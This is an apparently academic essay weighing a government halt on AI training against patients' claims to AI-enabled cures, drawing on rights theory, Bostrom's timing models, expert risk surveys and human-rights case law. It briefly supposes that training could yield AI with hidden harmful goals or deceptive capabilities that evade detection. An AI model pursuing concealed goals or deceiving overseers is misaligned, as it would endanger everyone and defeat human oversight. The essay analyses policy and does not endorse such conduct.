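The company's own delay involves more coercion than the table suggests. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale pointed out in 1923 that property law is a system of threats. If a scientist copied Anthropic's unreleased weights to look for a cure, the state could send her to prison. But this law existed before the delay and would apply without it. The government may be responsible for giving companies so much control over their models, but it didn't decide to delay this one.

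The patient's position is less secure than the companies', because a ban can coerce engineers whichever baseline we use, while taking a cure from her only on some baselines. Suppose that without public help for chips, electricity and research, the company could not have trained the model until 2040. Compared with that world, a one-year ban leaves her no worse off. She can reasonably object that the company did have that help and was about to start training. This shows that the ban delayed her cure, whether or not it also meets Matthew Hanser's conditions for preventing a rescue.

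The government can then answer that it was never obliged to give the help that made the cure possible so soon, and could have withdrawn it at any time. Her best reply is that Article 15(2) of the Covenant requires states to take steps to develop science. If the government owed the public some of that help, she can include it in the baseline and say that the ban took away what the help would have produced. But then her complaint that the government interfered depends partly on a positive duty to help.

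## Is there a right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk, and is it a negative right?

The government ordered the halt to protect people like a schoolteacher in Nairobi who is healthy, rarely uses AI, and has no say over what companies in California do. Suppose one of those companies is about to train a model that its own engineers think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth, and nobody has asked the teacher whether she accepts that risk.

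If the company goes ahead, the model most likely won't harm her. Her complaint would be that the company risked her life, and philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk can by itself violate a right.

### Why risk is hard for theories of rights

Rights are easiest to state for acts whose results are certain. The teacher has a right that nobody kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she also had a right that nobody do anything that might kill her, nobody could drive a car in her town, because every driver slightly raises her chance of dying. Almost everything else people do together would have to stop too.

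The view that only actual harm violates a right is no better. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. The sleeper is unharmed, but the gunman surely violated his rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander would have been entitled to use force to prevent it, and the state would be entitled to punish it. A right against actual harm alone would also be useless against a risk of extinction, because a company that took the risk would have wronged nobody if humanity survived, and nobody would be left to complain if it didn't.

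Robert Nozick looked for a line between the two extremes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). One could forbid any act for which the probability of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds some threshold. But the natural-rights tradition he worked in holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A threshold low enough to forbid stealing a penny would also forbid many activities with a tiny chance of killing someone, and a higher one would allow the theft of small sums. Nozick could not see a principled place to set the threshold.

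### Prohibition or payment

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act. Society can prohibit it and punish it even when it does no damage, allow it if the person compensates anyone who is hurt, or allow it only if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not they are hurt.

Compensating people after they are hurt works tolerably well for car accidents. It can't work for extinction, because the victims and everyone at the company responsible would be dead. Nozick saw that compensation is difficult whenever the victim dies, and he suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to collect whatever became due on their deaths. This right would be worthless after an extinction, since the buyer wouldn't survive to collect.

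Paying everyone in advance would at least give the teacher something. But Nozick expected the cost of working out and paying for each person's risk to be enormous even for ordinary activities, and here the company would have to pay the whole world. He also thought society may prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated, which plausibly include acts that risk extinction.

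The remaining option is prohibition. Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If the law bars an epileptic from driving in a society where nearly everyone drives, the people it protects should compensate him for the disadvantage. But they would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory they stopped from using an efficient but very dangerous process. The AI company resembles the factory, because it loses its most profitable plan but can still sell the models it has.

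Nozick admitted that this depends on how we describe the act. Russian roulette can also be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and everyone is allowed to have fun. An AI company could likewise describe its training run as a riskier way of writing software.

### A right that other goods can outweigh

Judith Jarvis Thomson takes rights seriously without treating them as absolute. Suppose a man needs a little of a drug to stay alive, and his neighbour, who is away, has plenty. He may take some, although she has a right that he not take it. He must compensate her afterwards, which suggests that she still had the right when he took it. For Thomson, whether he may infringe her right depends on how much good he would do and how badly the loss would affect her.

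Thomson rejected a right against all risks, because driving past a stranger would then infringe the stranger's rights. She also considered and rejected a right against high risks only.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, uses Thomson's account of rights to defend an idea she rejected, that everyone has a right that others impose no risk of harm on them, however small. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as one unit of certain harm. An ordinary drive places a tiny burden on the people it endangers, and the trip's usefulness or pleasure is enough to justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

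On this view, the company infringes the teacher's right by exposing her to a one-in-a-thousand risk, and would still infringe it if the risk were one in a million. Her right is negative, because the company can respect it by not training the model. But whether the company may go ahead also depends on how much good the model would do. Some risks, like the one from the radiation, are normally too great for any amount of good to justify, but McCarthy leaves the threshold to intuition.

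McCarthy explains why it matters that the company endangers so many people. A man can get rid of a poisonous chemical by dumping it in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or by pouring it into a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million risk. A right that covered only high risks might rule out the pond and permit the river, although the river is far more likely to kill someone. McCarthy thinks the million small claims add up to a stronger one, but admits that nobody has a complete theory of how rights add up.

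Eight billion other people would have the same kind of claim as the teacher. But adding up their claims gives no extra weight to everyone dying together. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone counts the same as eight billion separate one-in-a-thousand risks, which would kill about eight million people and spare the rest. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also end humanity's future. If so, something other than the rights of people now alive must explain why it is worse.

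McCarthy also thinks that someone who is about to infringe a right should normally seek consent first, unless doing so would be too burdensome. No company could ask eight billion people for consent, but this excuses it from asking only if its act would already do enough good to be justified.

### What does a risk take from someone who comes to no harm?

McCarthy's right fits many of our judgments about risk, but it leaves unclear why the sleeper should mind if he wakes up unhurt and never finds out. John Oberdiek answers that a risk can reduce a person's autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even if she misses them all, the traps left her fewer safe ways to go. He draws on Joseph Raz's view that people lead lives of their own by choosing from a variety of options.

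A reviewer for Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, objected to this, arguing that a risk "limits" someone's options only metaphorically. Thomas Rowe raises a related problem in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would rely on, and Rowe denies that risks of this kind are harmful in themselves. If the evidence pointed to a trap on a path that had none, a walker could still take that path safely.

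Extinction is an odd case for Oberdiek. Someone who lives beside a dangerous factory might move away, but the teacher has nowhere to go, which makes her complaint more serious in one way. Yet the danger is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't close off some options and leave others open. And if a one-in-a-thousand chance of death makes an option unsafe, nuclear weapons may already have left her with no safe options to lose. Oberdiek could reply that safety comes in degrees, and that the company has made every option a little less safe. This seems right, but her complaint is then mostly about her chance of dying, and the talk of options adds little.

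Autonomy helps explain why a person's consent matters. She might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for a knee operation. She can still object when strangers accept the same risk on her behalf, even if they believe she would gain from it.

### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he objects to justifying one person's risk by another person's benefit. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he looks for a rule that allows exceptions to the right without sacrificing anyone.

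If nobody may expose the teacher to a risk unless she gains more than she risks, traffic would have to stop, because she doesn't benefit from strangers' journeys. Letting people exchange the same risk solves this, since drivers accept from each other the same danger they impose. But people also need to exchange different risks. One town may live with pollution from a factory whose products it never uses, while buying things from a factory that pollutes another town. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone if the wider system of exchanging risks is equitable and she benefits from it. Without the equity requirement, the system could leave a lower class with all the dangerous jobs, as long as its members were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

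The teacher might gain from the new model if its medicines reached Nairobi on fair terms. A company that shared the benefits widely would therefore have a better case than one that sold only to the rich. The company would have to explain how she might gain, and couldn't just cite the total benefit for the world.

Traffic is still a poor comparison, because the company's engineers impose a far greater risk on the teacher than she imposes on them. An exchange of risks also requires a future in which people who lose in one way can gain in another, and extinction would leave no such future. Hansson makes a similar point about choosing the option with the best average result. This is a fairly reliable way to save lives in road safety, because chance variations average out over so many accidents, but a nuclear war could never be averaged out in this way.

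Hansson doesn't give everyone a veto over the risks others impose, because that would create "a society of stalemates". So the teacher can't stop the company merely by withholding consent, but she can refuse to be counted as a willing partner in a trade from which she gets little.

### The tiny extinction risks of ordinary life

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who believe in moral duties can't oppose advanced AI for exposing others to catastrophic risk without hypocrisy, because they risk other people's lives whenever they drive to work. Even someone who plays outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Once believers in moral duties argue about which probabilities are too high, Decker writes, they have "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only results matter.

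This last step needs more argument. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 deaths on average, while releasing the gas would cause ten. Someone who believes in rights can know both figures and still refuse to send him.

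The comparison with playing outside is harder to answer. McCarthy would have to say that a child who goes out to play infringes everyone's rights very slightly, and that her fun justifies it. Smith thinks this makes rights too easy to override. In his example, a man makes toast and so creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills his neighbour. If a craving for toast can justify infringing the neighbour's right, that right gives the neighbour little protection.

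Smith then compares the toast with another game of Russian roulette, in which the gunman picks one revolver at random from a huge set, only one of which holds a bullet. With enough revolvers, the game is less likely to kill the neighbour than the toaster is. It is still wrong, and a bystander may still use force to stop it, so probability can't be the only difference. McCarthy would appeal to the gunman's intentions, because the point of Russian roulette is to impose a risk. Smith replies that the gunman may have no wish to endanger anyone. Perhaps his toaster is broken and he is playing because somebody has offered him toast if he does, but that hardly makes the game more acceptable.

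Smith's own answer depends on how much explanation a death would need. If the toaster killed the neighbour, people would ask how it happened, and the answer would involve faulty wiring, a gas leak or some other unusual event. If the revolver killed him, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in that one. Smith suggests that people have a right against risks of this second kind, where the harm would be a normal result of the act.

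This is the best reply to Decker. A child's game could end the human race only through a long series of very unlikely events. When such events are more likely, as in a pandemic, governments do tell people to stay at home, and few people think that hypocritical.

Whether the reply covers AI depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Many people who fear the next models think that training could easily produce a system with harmful goals, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect them. If so, a disaster would need no more explanation than a bullet in the chamber. The company will answer that several safeguards would have to fail at once, which would make a disaster seem more like a house fire. Smith's test seems too generous to the company, because a chain of unusual failures can still be fairly probable. Smith allows that people might also have a right against high probabilities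 of harm, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would be a strong candidate for such a right.

### What experts estimate

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real estimates are mostly higher. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. If governments and organisations added no new safeguards, they thought AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, had the highest chance of causing catastrophe, at 21.5 percent on average. With practical safeguards, they still put this chance above 10 percent.

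In this study, "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused losses that large. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not tested predictions.

Estimates of extinction risk are lower. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at about 0.4 percent.

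In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the typical respondent answered 5 percent. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, typically answered 10 percent. The second event is narrower, so its probability should be lower. Answers that vary this much with the wording are a poor basis for a precise threshold.

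The estimates also cover AI as a whole, whereas the teacher's complaint is about one model, and nobody knows how much that model would add to the risk. Still, very few experts think the danger is as small as the risk from making toast.

### What the company owes her and what a government owes her

The teacher's claim against the company is negative, because the company can honour it by not training the model. It would owe her this even if there were no treaties or courts. Her claim is still negative if she asks only that the company train safely, though that sounds like a demand for a service. The company has to take precautions only if it chooses to create the danger, just as a motorist needs working brakes only if he drives.

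A person's claim against her government is usually positive, because protecting her from a company's dangerous model requires the government to pass laws, hire inspectors and stop the company if necessary. If the government itself trains a dangerous model, for instance in a military laboratory, she also has a negative claim against it.

She needs the positive claim partly because the danger may come from many companies. Nozick noticed that many acts, each too safe to worry about, can together pose a serious threat that no one person is responsible for. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to decide which to allow, and a single developer can't decide that for the others.

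On Philippa Foot's ranking, the teacher's positive claim to protection could lose to the patient's complaint that the government interfered. The government can reply that it is enforcing the teacher's negative right. Police provide a service when they stop a gunman, but that doesn't give the gunman a better claim to continue. The reply works only if training the model would violate the teacher's right, and on McCarthy's view that depends on how much good the model would do.

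### Does the right to life oblige states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the sister treaty to the one that covers science. In its negative form, the right to life forbids states to take life arbitrarily. Private companies have only a non-binding responsibility to respect it, under UN principles on business and human rights.

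They therefore rely on the positive form, which requires states to protect life from other threats. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, requires states to act with due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, including by licensing and supervising them. States can also be responsible for harm that activities on their territory cause to people abroad, such as a teacher in Nairobi.

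Druzin and colleagues respond to the uncertainty about AI with the *precautionary principle*, which holds, roughly, that states should not put off measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They argue that the principle has become part of general international law and of the right to life, so disagreement about the risk of extinction doesn't excuse inaction.

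Each step has some support, but the conclusion goes further than the precedents. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to life to hold the police responsible for failing to protect a particular person. Druzin and colleagues reasonably answer that the court applies a broader duty to dangerous activities, but the danger in those cases was familiar. Experts had warned the authorities about a methane explosion at the Turkish waste site before one happened in 1993. With AI, experts still disagree about whether the feared mechanism exists.

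The environmental precedents have limits too. The Human Rights Committee has expressly endorsed precaution under the right to life only for environmental threats. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as shifting the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this, but still think it logical to make AI developers prove that their products are safe.

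Part of their argument would rule out too much. They write that no aim could justify developing AI if the unintended result were human extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but a government has to decide about a chance of extinction. If any such chance were disproportionate, the child in Decker's example would not be allowed to go out to play.

The patient can also argue from the right to life. The Human Rights Committee's list of threats that call for state action includes life-threatening diseases such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. If states must protect life from uncertain dangers, they may also have to support uncertain cures. The teacher can answer that stopping people from creating a danger is a more definite duty than finding a cure for an existing one, but both can still cite the right to life.

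Druzin and colleagues hope that people will enforce the duty through human rights tribunals. The teacher would find this difficult, because no international human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States, which has also not agreed to let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Even a state that accepted the duty could choose how to carry it out, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form regulation should take. They make a reasonable case that a state may not ignore the danger, but they don't show that it must halt training.

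They also mention a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, on which it permits restrictions without requiring them. This reading would be of little use to a teacher who wanted to force a reluctant government to act, but it would help a government defend an existing halt against the patient's challenge.

### The reactor and the collider

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt with similar claims under the German constitution, which also obliges the state to protect life. The *Kalkar* decision (1978) arose from a farmer's challenge to the permit for a nearby fast-breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The court had to decide whether the law used to license such reactors was constitutional.

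The court upheld the law. It held that a nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one triggered the state's duty to protect. But it refused to demand absolute safety, since that would prevent the licensing of almost any technology. Once experts had used the best available knowledge to practically rule out a disaster, everyone had to live with the remaining uncertainty, which lawyers call the *residual risk*. The court left it mainly to parliament and the government to decide what to do when the facts were uncertain.

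The teacher could take some comfort from the licensing standard, which required whatever precautions the latest science showed to be necessary. If one of them was not yet technically possible, the authorities had to refuse the licence. Under a similar law for AI, a company could not defend itself by arguing that it had used the best safety methods available if those methods were not good enough. But parliament had chosen this standard for nuclear power, and the court did not hold that every dangerous technology needs one like it.

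In 2010 the court considered a case about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. A woman feared that it would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth, and she wanted the German government to use its influence at CERN, the organisation that runs the collider, to stop the experiments.

The court refused to take up her complaint. It accepted that she feared an enormous harm, but held that she still had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause it. She had to engage with the scientific arguments against her and could not rely on a general distrust of physics. Otherwise, the court reasoned, anyone could block any research project by predicting a disaster.

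The teacher would have a better case against AI than against the collider. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than people, and many of the experts who take the danger seriously work on AI themselves. Her explanation of how a catastrophe might happen would probably be good enough for a German court to listen. But after *Kalkar*, she would still have to persuade the court that the government's response fell outside the wide range of choices the constitution allows.

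## How much does the benefit claim weigh against the risk claim on each reading?

A government choosing between the patient and the teacher could estimate how many people would die with the halt and without it, and choose the option with fewer deaths, without asking whose right is negative and whose is positive. Once there is a figure that counts all deaths alike, one can work out how much the distinction between the two kinds of right would change it.

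### Bostrom's comparison of lifespans

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that doing without superintelligence is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares building it to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, and thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is a mistake. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal heart attack each day. She might die during the operation, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health.

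His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch instead kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy as long as

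(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom admits he chose "somewhat arbitrarily" to make his point. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

Bostrom doesn't offer 97 percent as an acceptable risk. He told a critic that the model shows only how life expectancy would change under its assumptions, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His calculation covers only people who are alive now, including their interest in staying alive, and gives no weight to the generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

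Counting those generations can change the answer completely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster economic growth. If humanity could otherwise last forever and future welfare counts as much as present welfare, survival has infinite value and no finite gain can make up for losing it. If the planner discounts the future, quick gains can outweigh even certain extinction later. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that people who care mainly about their own survival could rationally accept still larger ones.

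A comparison of rights leaves those generations out too, because someone who is never born can't complain that anyone violated her rights.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A government can also delay a launch while researchers make AI safer, and Bostrom has a second model for this. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as

p × (m + r) > m − n

where p is the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If p is 20 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is about eight months from now. If research makes no progress at all, it is best to launch immediately even when p is 95 percent, because people who wait will die anyway and gain nothing by waiting.

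The eight-month figure rests on a simplification that favours speed. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, while his figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people die late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his formula assumes. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years. This overestimates the wait, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but on these assumptions the best wait would still be measured in years.

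A small concern for future people has a similar effect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the case with a 20 percent risk, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent. Each person could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

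### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

The commenter who reran the model also noticed a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. On that interpretation, killing 97 percent of people now to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each comes out ahead in the simplest model, because 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find this monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97 percent of people, because the survivors could have descendants.

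Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and that the mass killing would produce an extremely unequal outcome. He also suggested that "going out and killing" a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if both have the same results by every measure.

In this second reply, Bostrom appeals to the distinction between doing and allowing, which his calculation leaves out. The reply is a fair defence of a government that merely permits AI development. It is a weaker defence of a company that launches the system, because the company would be doing something that might kill everyone, and the teacher's complaint was against the company. If the difference between killing people and allowing them to die matters, it should count on both sides of the comparison.

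### A one-year halt, with different weights

The following example is only illustrative. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. A one-year halt can't cost more lives than that, even if the next AI models would have ended disease and ageing on the day they arrived. If every death counts the same, the halt saves more lives than it costs when

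cut in extinction risk × 8.2 billion > 62 million

A halt therefore has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. Cutting it from 5 percent to 4 percent would be enough, but cutting it to only 4.5 percent would not.

Suppose a death counts ten times as much when it violates a negative right as when it violates a positive one. Ten is used for convenience, since nobody has a way to measure the true ratio.

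If the halt only withholds aid from patients, while the developers actively endanger everyone, deaths from a catastrophe count ten times as much as deaths from delay. The halt then needs to cut the risk by only about 0.076 points. If the halt counts as killing the patients, while a government that didn't impose it would merely be failing to stop a danger that others create, deaths from delay count ten times as much and the required cut rises to about 7.6 points. If preventing a rescue is morally the same as letting someone die, as Matthew Hanser argued, and failing to protect someone is too, neither side gets the extra weight and the required cut stays at 0.76 points.

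These figures assume that AI would have prevented every death in the year. If it would have prevented only a tenth of them, they all shrink by the same factor:

| How the deaths count | Cut needed if AI would prevent all deaths | Cut needed if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths count the same | 0.76 points | 0.076 points |
| Halt withholds aid, developers endanger people | 0.076 points | 0.0076 points |
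| Halt kills, government fails to stop the risk | 7.6 points | 0.76 points |
| Both count as letting die | 0.76 points | 0.076 points |

A tenfold weight thus produces a hundredfold gap between the readings most and least favourable to the halt. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about whether blocking a cure is like killing, and the rest from disagreement about whether the government should consider the wrong that the developers would do or only its own conduct. If the halt counts as killing patients and the developers' risk also counts as killing, the required cut returns to 0.76.

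The 7.6 figure is the hardest to defend. It holds only if blocking a remote and uncertain cure is as bad as killing, and if the government treats a danger that companies create like a natural disaster. But a government that stops the companies would be enforcing the teacher's negative right. The 0.076 figure also has a weakness. It holds only if training the model would violate people's rights, and on David McCarthy's view that depends partly on how much good the model would do. A government unsure about both questions could reasonably look for a cut between 0.076 and 0.76 points, if it accepted the other assumptions.

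For someone who puts the total risk at 5 percent, as the typical AI researcher did in Katja Grace's survey, a cut of 0.76 percentage points means one year has to remove about 15 percent of that risk. A cut of 0.076 points means removing 1.5 percent of it. A cut of 7.6 points would be impossible because it exceeds the total risk.

### How many deaths would AI prevent?

Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because most new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Even a tenth of all deaths may therefore be too high an estimate for the models that a one-year halt would affect. If the halt delayed treatments that would save one in a hundred of the people who die, it would need to cut the risk by only 0.0076 percentage points on equal weights.

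The expected number of lives lost to the halt also falls as the danger rises. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a delay would normally mean more deaths from disease, but argue that this one wouldn't, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They are convinced that an early launch would almost certainly kill everyone, but their point holds at lower risks as well, because AI can save patients only if it doesn't kill them first. If the chance of a fatal launch is 20 percent, a year's delay loses at most 80 percent of 62 million lives, or about 50 million, and the required cut in risk falls from 0.76 to about 0.6 percentage points.

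Yudkowsky and Soares also list other ways to help the dying, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines, narrowly focused medical AI and preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Each patient saved in one of these ways is one fewer death to blame on the halt. Cancer vaccines are in trials, but nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain, and hardly anyone signs up for preservation. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current preservation methods work, but he sees formidable social obstacles to wider use.

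### Would a halt cut the risk at all?

The patient's losses have to be weighed against a pause's effect on risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that, while it lasts, removes the danger of moving to more capable AI but leaves the danger from existing AI, so each month of waiting adds some risk. In this model, a pause reduces total risk only if safety research during it lowers the danger of later advances by more than the waiting adds.

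If research achieves nothing, each month of the pause adds risk at the current rate. If research reduces that rate by about 5 percent a month, a 12-month pause adds only as much risk as nine months at the current rate, and researchers also know more when development resumes. So a government that stopped safety research as well as training might raise the risk. The halt would then fail on every row of the table, because people would die both from the delayed benefits and from the added risk.

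The timing of the halt also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. If he is right, a year's halt now would lead to about as many deaths as a year's halt later, but would improve safety less.

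This assumes that someone will be able to stop at that point. Bostrom notes that the leading company could use up its lead over rivals on extra precautions, but that the lead is currently a few months at most. The system might also be dangerous before release, as many supporters of an early halt fear.

Bostrom lists several ways a halt could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A critic on LessWrong answered that most of these describe a halt that has failed, and that a successful one would also restrain work on chips and algorithms. But a government can't be sure that a halt it orders will succeed, so it has to include the chance of failure when it estimates how much the halt would reduce risk.

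### Should anyone add up the claims?

The calculation treats 62 million deaths as 62 million times as bad as one. Some philosophers reject this step. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that nobody suffers the total of several people's losses, so there is no automatic reason to save five strangers instead of one. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. He argued that we should stop the broadcast to free the technician, however many viewers would miss the match, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

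Suppose the patient has a 50 percent chance of dying during the year of the halt, and the next models have a one-in-ten chance of producing a treatment in time. The halt then lowers her chance of survival by five percentage points. Suppose it also lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one point. Counting lives favours the halt, because it would save 82 million people on average, and at most 62 million would die because of it. But the patient loses five points, while no one else gains more than one. If the government compares people one at a time by how the halt changes their chances, she has the strongest complaint and the halt is wrong.

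She would still win if she were the only patient in the world. The government would then have to let companies run an additional one-in-a-hundred risk of killing everyone to give one woman a small chance of a cure, which is hard to accept. The same method has trouble condemning the man in McCarthy's example who pours poison into a river, since no one downstream faces more than a tiny risk.

Someone who dislikes adding up claims can avoid this by comparing what might actually happen to people instead of their chances beforehand. If the catastrophe comes, each victim loses as much as the patient does, her life, so their complaints are equally serious. Taurek would see no reason to prefer the larger group, but Scanlon thought that numbers could break a tie between equally serious claims, so on his view preventing the catastrophe would take priority. This method has the opposite problem, because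 if any possible death counts as a death, however improbable, the government could justify stopping almost any activity.

Alex Voorhoeve argues for an intermediate view, on which claims can add up if each is serious enough compared with the opposing claim. Many people's lost legs might then outweigh one person's life, but any number of headaches could not. A one-point chance of death is probably serious enough to count, though this is not obvious, because few people would treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying this year like a headache.

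### Weights or limits?

Multiplying by ten may also misdescribe what rights do. A weight makes a violation harder to justify, but a large enough benefit can always justify it. Many philosophers think of a right as a limit on what people may do to produce benefits. A surgeon may not kill one patient for organs that would save five others, and raising the number to nine brings her no closer to being allowed to. At some point, perhaps when a whole city is at stake, the right gives way. Nozick treated rights as limits of this kind but avoided saying whether people may violate them to prevent a moral catastrophe.

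The halt might lead to millions of deaths, and so might the models. Both numbers may be far above the point at which most people think rights give way. If rights stop restricting what a government may do at that scale, the government should go back to counting deaths on both sides equally. The required cut would then be 0.76 points again, whichever claim was negative. The distinction between negative and positive claims, which is decisive when one life is weighed against five, could therefore matter much less when the whole population is at risk.

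But limits can also apply to the size of a risk. The teacher might have a right that nobody expose her to more than, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of death without her consent, whatever the benefits. The patient might have a similar right that nobody delay her treatment beyond a certain date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies such limits to a company's plans. It first excludes any pause that would leave the risk above a ceiling or delay the AI past a deadline, then compares the rest. If safety research were slow enough, no schedule would satisfy both limits. The government would then have to decide which one to break, and calling both of them rights wouldn't settle the choice.

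In human rights law, the right to life is a limit with conditions. As Druzin and colleagues explain, the UN Human Rights Committee counts a deprivation of life as arbitrary if the law doesn't provide for it, if it is out of proportion to its aim, or if a less harmful method was available. The simple calculation has no equivalent of this last condition. Suppose a specialised medical AI that endangered nobody could also find the patient's cure. In the calculation, this alternative would only reduce the benefit lost by halting the general model, but under the legal test it could make it impermissible to take the risk at all.

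### Everyone is on both sides

Both the patient and the teacher could benefit from the cure, and both bear the risk, although the discussion so far has treated the patient only as wanting the cure and the teacher only as bearing the risk. The patient would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and the teacher may one day fall ill. Each could weigh her own chance of being cured against her risk of dying in a catastrophe.

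A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year. If the halt cuts the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, it removes more than ten times as much risk of death for her as it could add. For a man with a few months to live, the halt adds more risk than it removes, if AI has any real prospect of saving him. Bostrom accepts that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person, and that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from its arriving sooner.

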